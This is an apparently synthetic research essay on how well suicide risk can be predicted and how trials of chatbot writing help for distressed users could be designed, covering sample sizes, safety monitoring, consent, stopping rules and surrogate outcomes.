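Research on predicting who will attempt suicide gives reason for modesty. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research. Franklin and Ribeiro's summary of the results is that hundreds of characteristics predict suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but only slightly better than random guessing.

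Computer models that combine many characteristics are much better at ranking people by suicide risk. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviews 64 models tested on more than 14 million people. Most had an overall accuracy score of at least 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. But for most models, no more than 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide.

These results are compatible because a model can rank people well and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts, but only 5.4% of patients in that group attempted suicide within 90 days. The ranking might help a clinic with limited staff decide whom to call first, but it would be a poor basis for telling any one of those patients what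 they are about to do.

Machine learning hasn't solved the problem. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found positive predictive values of 6% to 17%. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients over time, the models missed more than half of those who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the models are too inaccurate for screening people or deciding who gets treatment.

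*The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* gives a more favourable average of 41%, but individual results range from 2% to 100%. Differences in base rates probably explain much of that range. Some researchers compare similar numbers of people who did and didn't attempt suicide, which makes attempts far more common in the study than in real life. *Suicide prediction models* (2020), a review responding to critics who see no clinical value in such tools, also calls the existing ones suboptimal.

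Clinicians aren't much better. In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment*, their judgement scored 0.67 on the same scale for attempts within one month and 0.60 for attempts within six months. So the close agreement among the three psychiatrists is little evidence that their labels would predict anything.

A chatbot might do better than these models because it reads what someone is writing tonight, while most of the models used old medical records. But the event is rarer over a shorter period. In an example from Spittal and colleagues, 6.5% of patients discharged from a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, and 2.1% within four weeks. Their hypothetical test is 20 times as likely to flag someone who will self-harm as someone who won't, slightly better than the ratio of 18 in the example above. About 58% of its flags would be right over a year, but only 30%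 over four weeks, and the share would be lower still over a single night.

### When a sound label leads to harm

Acting on a label can make people worse off even when the label is valid. A large American trial tested two ways of reaching out to outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016) explain in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* that such answers are linked to a nearly 4% risk of a suicide attempt over the following year.

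The researchers randomly assigned 18,882 patients to one of three groups. Care managers sent messages to the first group to check on their risk and keep them in treatment. The second group was offered online training in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for people who harm themselves. The third continued with usual care and heard nothing from the researchers.

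*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports that 206 people offered skills training harmed themselves within 18 months, compared with 162 in usual care, in groups of about 6,200 each. The estimated risk was 29% higher with skills training, with a confidence interval from 2% to 64%. Care management made no detectable difference.

Some of the excess could come from better recording, if contact with a skills coach made people more likely to seek medical care after harming themselves. But care managers also stayed in touch with their patients, and self-harm did not rise significantly in that group. The effect on self-harm serious enough to cause death or a hospital stay was similar in size but not statistically significant. Still, the skills came from a respected therapy, and few people would have guessed that a voluntary online course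 might do harm. A chatbot's offer of a calming exercise instead of a poem could also do harm, and it deserves suspicion until someone tests it.

This trial couldn't show a differential effect, because everyone in it had frequent suicidal thoughts. A successful trial of acting on labels wouldn't necessarily show one either. If a flag led to a phone call from a counsellor and attempts fell, the call might account for the whole drop, and helping with the poem might have made no difference. To learn about the writing help, researchers would have to randomise the help itself, both among writers who are coping and among writers in danger.

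### How many people a trial would need

Researchers usually want a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equally sized groups, a trial needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Guo estimates the average benefit of expressive writing at *d* = 0.12, so a trial would need about 1,090 people per group to detect it.

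For suicide attempts, a trial needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)² people per group, where *p* and *q* are the attempt rates in the two groups. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 people per group.

Detecting a differential effect takes many more people. Comparing two halves of Sbarra's sample doubled the standard error, and making up for that takes a sample four times as large. So if coping writers and writers in danger are equally common, a trial needs four times as many people to detect a differential effect as to detect a main effect of the same size. If a share *f* of writers is in the smaller group, the trial must be 1 / [*f*(1 − *f*)] times as large, which is about 11 times when one writer in ten is in danger.

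| What the trial must detect | Total participants for a symptom score (0.12) | Total participants for attempts (one percentage point) |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 2,200 | 7,600 |
| Differential effect of the same size, equal groups | 8,700 | 31,000 |
| Differential effect of the same size, one in ten in danger | 24,000 | 85,000 |

The sample sizes for detecting differential effects on attempts are rough estimates, because attempts would be more common among the writers in danger. Even so, they are far larger than those of any trial of writing so far, including the Harvey trial with 1,090 women.

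A reversal would be easier to detect. If help improved one group by 0.12 and harmed the other by 0.12, the effects would differ by 0.24, and researchers would need only a quarter as many people. That is about 2,200 if the groups were the same size, or 6,100 if one writer in ten were in the group that is harmed. With groups of the same size, the average effect would be zero, so researchers who find no average effect in a large trial can't rule out a reversal unless they measured the trait that separates the groups.

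Errors in the labels raise the numbers again. If one writer in ten is in danger, as assumed before, then two thirds of the writers flagged by the classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity are in danger, and so are about 1% of those it doesn't flag. Comparing flagged with unflagged writers would therefore show only about 66% of the true differential effect, which would raise the multiplier from about 11 to about 20.

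### Ways to run the study

Randomising reply styles is the most direct design. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to a chatbot for at least five minutes at a time. The researchers randomly varied the medium (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and the topic (open-ended, non-personal or personal). A trial of writing help could similarly assign people to a model that asks questions, one that suggests sentences, or one that helps them keep a factual diary. But with about 327 people for each medium, the 28-day trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more between two media, so a trial of writing help would need to be much larger.

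Researchers couldn't ethically run a trial in which a model drafts farewell letters for people who have described a suicide plan. But they could have the model decline every such request and randomise what it offers instead, such as help writing a message to a relative or a list of coping steps and contacts. That trial would show which alternative is most useful to people in danger, though not whether drafting the letter does harm.

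A company could also learn a lot from how it releases updates. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would keep short notes on earlier signs of danger, so that it could interpret a request in a new conversation in light of an old one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in tests, safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. These tests measured replies in simulated situations, not what later happened to users.

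If a company randomly chose which regions received such a change first, researchers could compare early and late regions over the same weeks. This staggered rollout could include millions of people, and nobody would go without the change for long. But an update usually alters several things at once, so researchers couldn't attribute a fall in self-harm to writing help alone. If only a small share of people in a region use the chatbot to write about their distress, an effect on them might also be too small to detect in the regional totals.

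Brief repeated surveys would follow individuals more closely. Volunteers could answer a model's questions about suicidal thoughts before writing, afterwards, the next morning and a week later. The model could randomly vary the kind of help it gives from one session to the next. Comparing each person with themselves removes stable differences between people, which makes the design efficient. But the effects of one session can carry over into another, and the design could miss slow harm. In the self-injury trial by Hooley and colleagues, the difference in suicidal ideation was clearest three months after the writing ended.

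Health and death records are the best source for suicide attempts and deaths, because they don't depend on people answering questionnaires. Simon and colleagues linked clinic records, insurance claims and death certificates, so they could count most serious events even among patients who ignored every message. But records miss self-harm that never leads to medical care, and in their trial the data could take three months or more to arrive. A good study would probably combine randomised replies with surveys for the first weeks and records for the following year.

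### Monitoring safety in an anonymous online trial

Chatbot users in danger may be anonymous and far from any clinic, so researchers need a way to respond without knowing who the users are. An Australian trial shows one way, reported in *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* (van Spijker, Werner-Seidler and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 418 adults with current suicidal thoughts and ran entirely online. Half received a six-week self-help course for suicidal thoughts. The others received a six-week course on healthy living, with modules on subjects such as nutrition and skin care.

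The safety procedure worked like this:

1. Before joining, each person had to contact a telephone counselling service, which gave them a code. The researchers and the service used this code instead of a name.
2. At each assessment, the website checked three answers about suicidal thoughts. The highest score on any of them triggered a message asking the person to contact the service.
3. If they didn't do so within two days, they received a reminder, and the researchers asked the service to contact them. This was possible only if the person had chosen to leave contact details.

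The procedure let people in serious danger take part, which most trials of online treatment don't allow. It also kept many people out. Of the 995 who consented, 549 never obtained a code. Some gave up while waiting on hold, and others avoided the service because of bad experiences with helplines. Chatbot users might be just as reluctant. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason for turning to AI was that people didn't want to burden others, and people with more serious problems were less keen on having the AI escalate a crisis.

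Suicidal thoughts declined in both groups, with no overall difference between them. Van Spijker and colleagues suggest that the monitoring and phone calls may have helped both groups. If so, these safety procedures protect participants but also make it harder to tell what the writing help would do on its own.

The alerts were difficult to interpret. Counsellors called 59 of the 207 people in the self-help group and 37 of the 211 in the other group, a statistically significant difference. This could be a sign of harm, but it could also be because the self-help group started with more intense suicidal thoughts and its course encouraged people to seek help. Twelve people in the self-help group and 11 in the other reported a suicide attempt, which doesn't suggest harm, but the trial was too small to reliably detect anything less than a rise from about 5% to about 13%.

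The researchers also lost touch with 46% of participants by six weeks and 66% by one year. Those who left had been more depressed and had reported more suicidal behaviour at the start than those who stayed. Because participants were anonymous, nobody could check whether any of them had died.

The trial is also a reason to be cautious about moderators. Van Spijker and colleagues tested five and found only that the course worked better for people who had been thinking about suicide for less time. An earlier Dutch trial of the same course found a different moderator, with larger effects for people with more severe suicidal thoughts. Five independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive when no real moderators exist.

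### Consent, privacy and stopping early

Someone who opens a chatbot in the middle of a crisis can't properly weigh a consent form. Researchers could ask people earlier, when they sign up or on an ordinary day, and remind them later that they can leave the trial. The people who agree may differ from those who don't, but informed consent matters more when a trial might do harm.

Simon and colleagues instead randomised patients without asking first, and sought consent only from those who were offered a programme. US rules allow this only if the research carries no more than minimal risk. The researchers argued that the study added little to the danger patients already faced, since the programmes drew on effective treatments and nobody had to accept them. Ethics boards agreed, but the higher rate of self-harm in the skills training group suggests that even careful people can misjudge this risk.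 Researchers who suspect that a kind of writing help is harmful would find it even harder to argue that testing it without consent carries minimal risk.

Protecting privacy can make it hard to count deaths, the most important outcome. The Australian researchers protected people's names but couldn't count deaths. Simon and colleagues could, because they worked inside health systems that had patients' identities on record. As a possible compromise, an independent body could hold the key linking chatbot accounts to health records and give researchers only the results, so that the company never sees medical data and the researchers never see names. But the texts can also identify people, since a letter to a sister may mention her job and her children. Researchers should avoid collecting full texts when a label or a word count would do.

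A trial also needs rules, written in advance, for when to stop. Simon and colleagues expected several hundred suicide attempts whatever they did, and reviewing any one attempt could not show whether a programme had caused it. So they planned to compare the groups three times a year, looking only for harm, and to show the results only to a statistician and an independent safety board. Each extra comparison increases the chance of a false alarm. With five comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, that chance rises to about 14%, so the board needs a stricter threshold for early results.

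The rules should also specify which outcomes count. Stopping for a significant excess of alerts might have led the Australian researchers to end the trial over a difference that had little to do with harm, while waiting for a significant excess of attempts could have meant many people were hurt first. A sensible board would look at attempts, suicidal thoughts and alerts together, and pause new enrolment while it investigated a worrying pattern.

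### Measures that stand in for outcomes

Because suicide attempts are rare, researchers often rely on surrogate outcomes, measures that stand in for the result they care about. A trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center tested pop-up warnings for doctors whose patients a computer model had rated as high risk. The warnings led to more face-to-face risk assessments than a less intrusive display did, according to EMJ's *Interruptive Alerts Boost Suicide Risk Screening*. More assessments are probably good, but they don't necessarily lead to fewer suicide attempts.

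The audit of Ash shows how a surrogate measure can conflict with a user's report. Stamatis and colleagues counted a conversation about self-injury as a failure if the chatbot gave no crisis resources. In one conversation counted as a failure, the user said afterwards that the urge to self-injure had gone away. The chatbot may have helped this person, or the relief may have been brief, and neither the lack of crisis resources nor the user's gratitude is enough to tell which.

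According to Varadarajan and colleagues, nobody has shown that existing evaluations of general-purpose chatbots predict safety or outcomes among real users at high risk. Researchers could start by checking whether people who receive higher-scoring replies later have fewer suicidal thoughts. Even that would partly be a surrogate outcome, since in the Bern trial of ASSIP, suicide attempts fell although suicidal thoughts did not fall more than in the control group.

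### Results that would count against the distinction

A trial should be able to disprove the claim that sorting writers protects them. Before starting, researchers should state what difference in effect between writers in danger and other writers would be too small to matter. A trial with about 8,700 people, half of them in danger, could estimate that difference to within about 0.08 standard deviations. If it were close to zero, the distinction might still be useful for finding people who need help, but not for deciding who may have help with a poem.

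The distinction would also be weakened if labels did not match what writers said about their purpose, or if a simple questionnaire about suicidal thoughts predicted the effect of writing help just as well. In the second case, the danger would depend on how unwell the person is, and analysing the text for signs of rehearsal would add nothing. If a differential effect disappeared with a second group of users, or with another company's model, it would deserve no more trust than the conflicting results on brooding.

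Some results would call for a different policy. If people in danger benefited more from scaffolding than anyone else, refusing them would be a mistake. If co-writing harmed both groups and scaffolding harmed neither, a company could ask every writer questions instead of drafting personal texts about death, and would not have to guess which writers were in danger.
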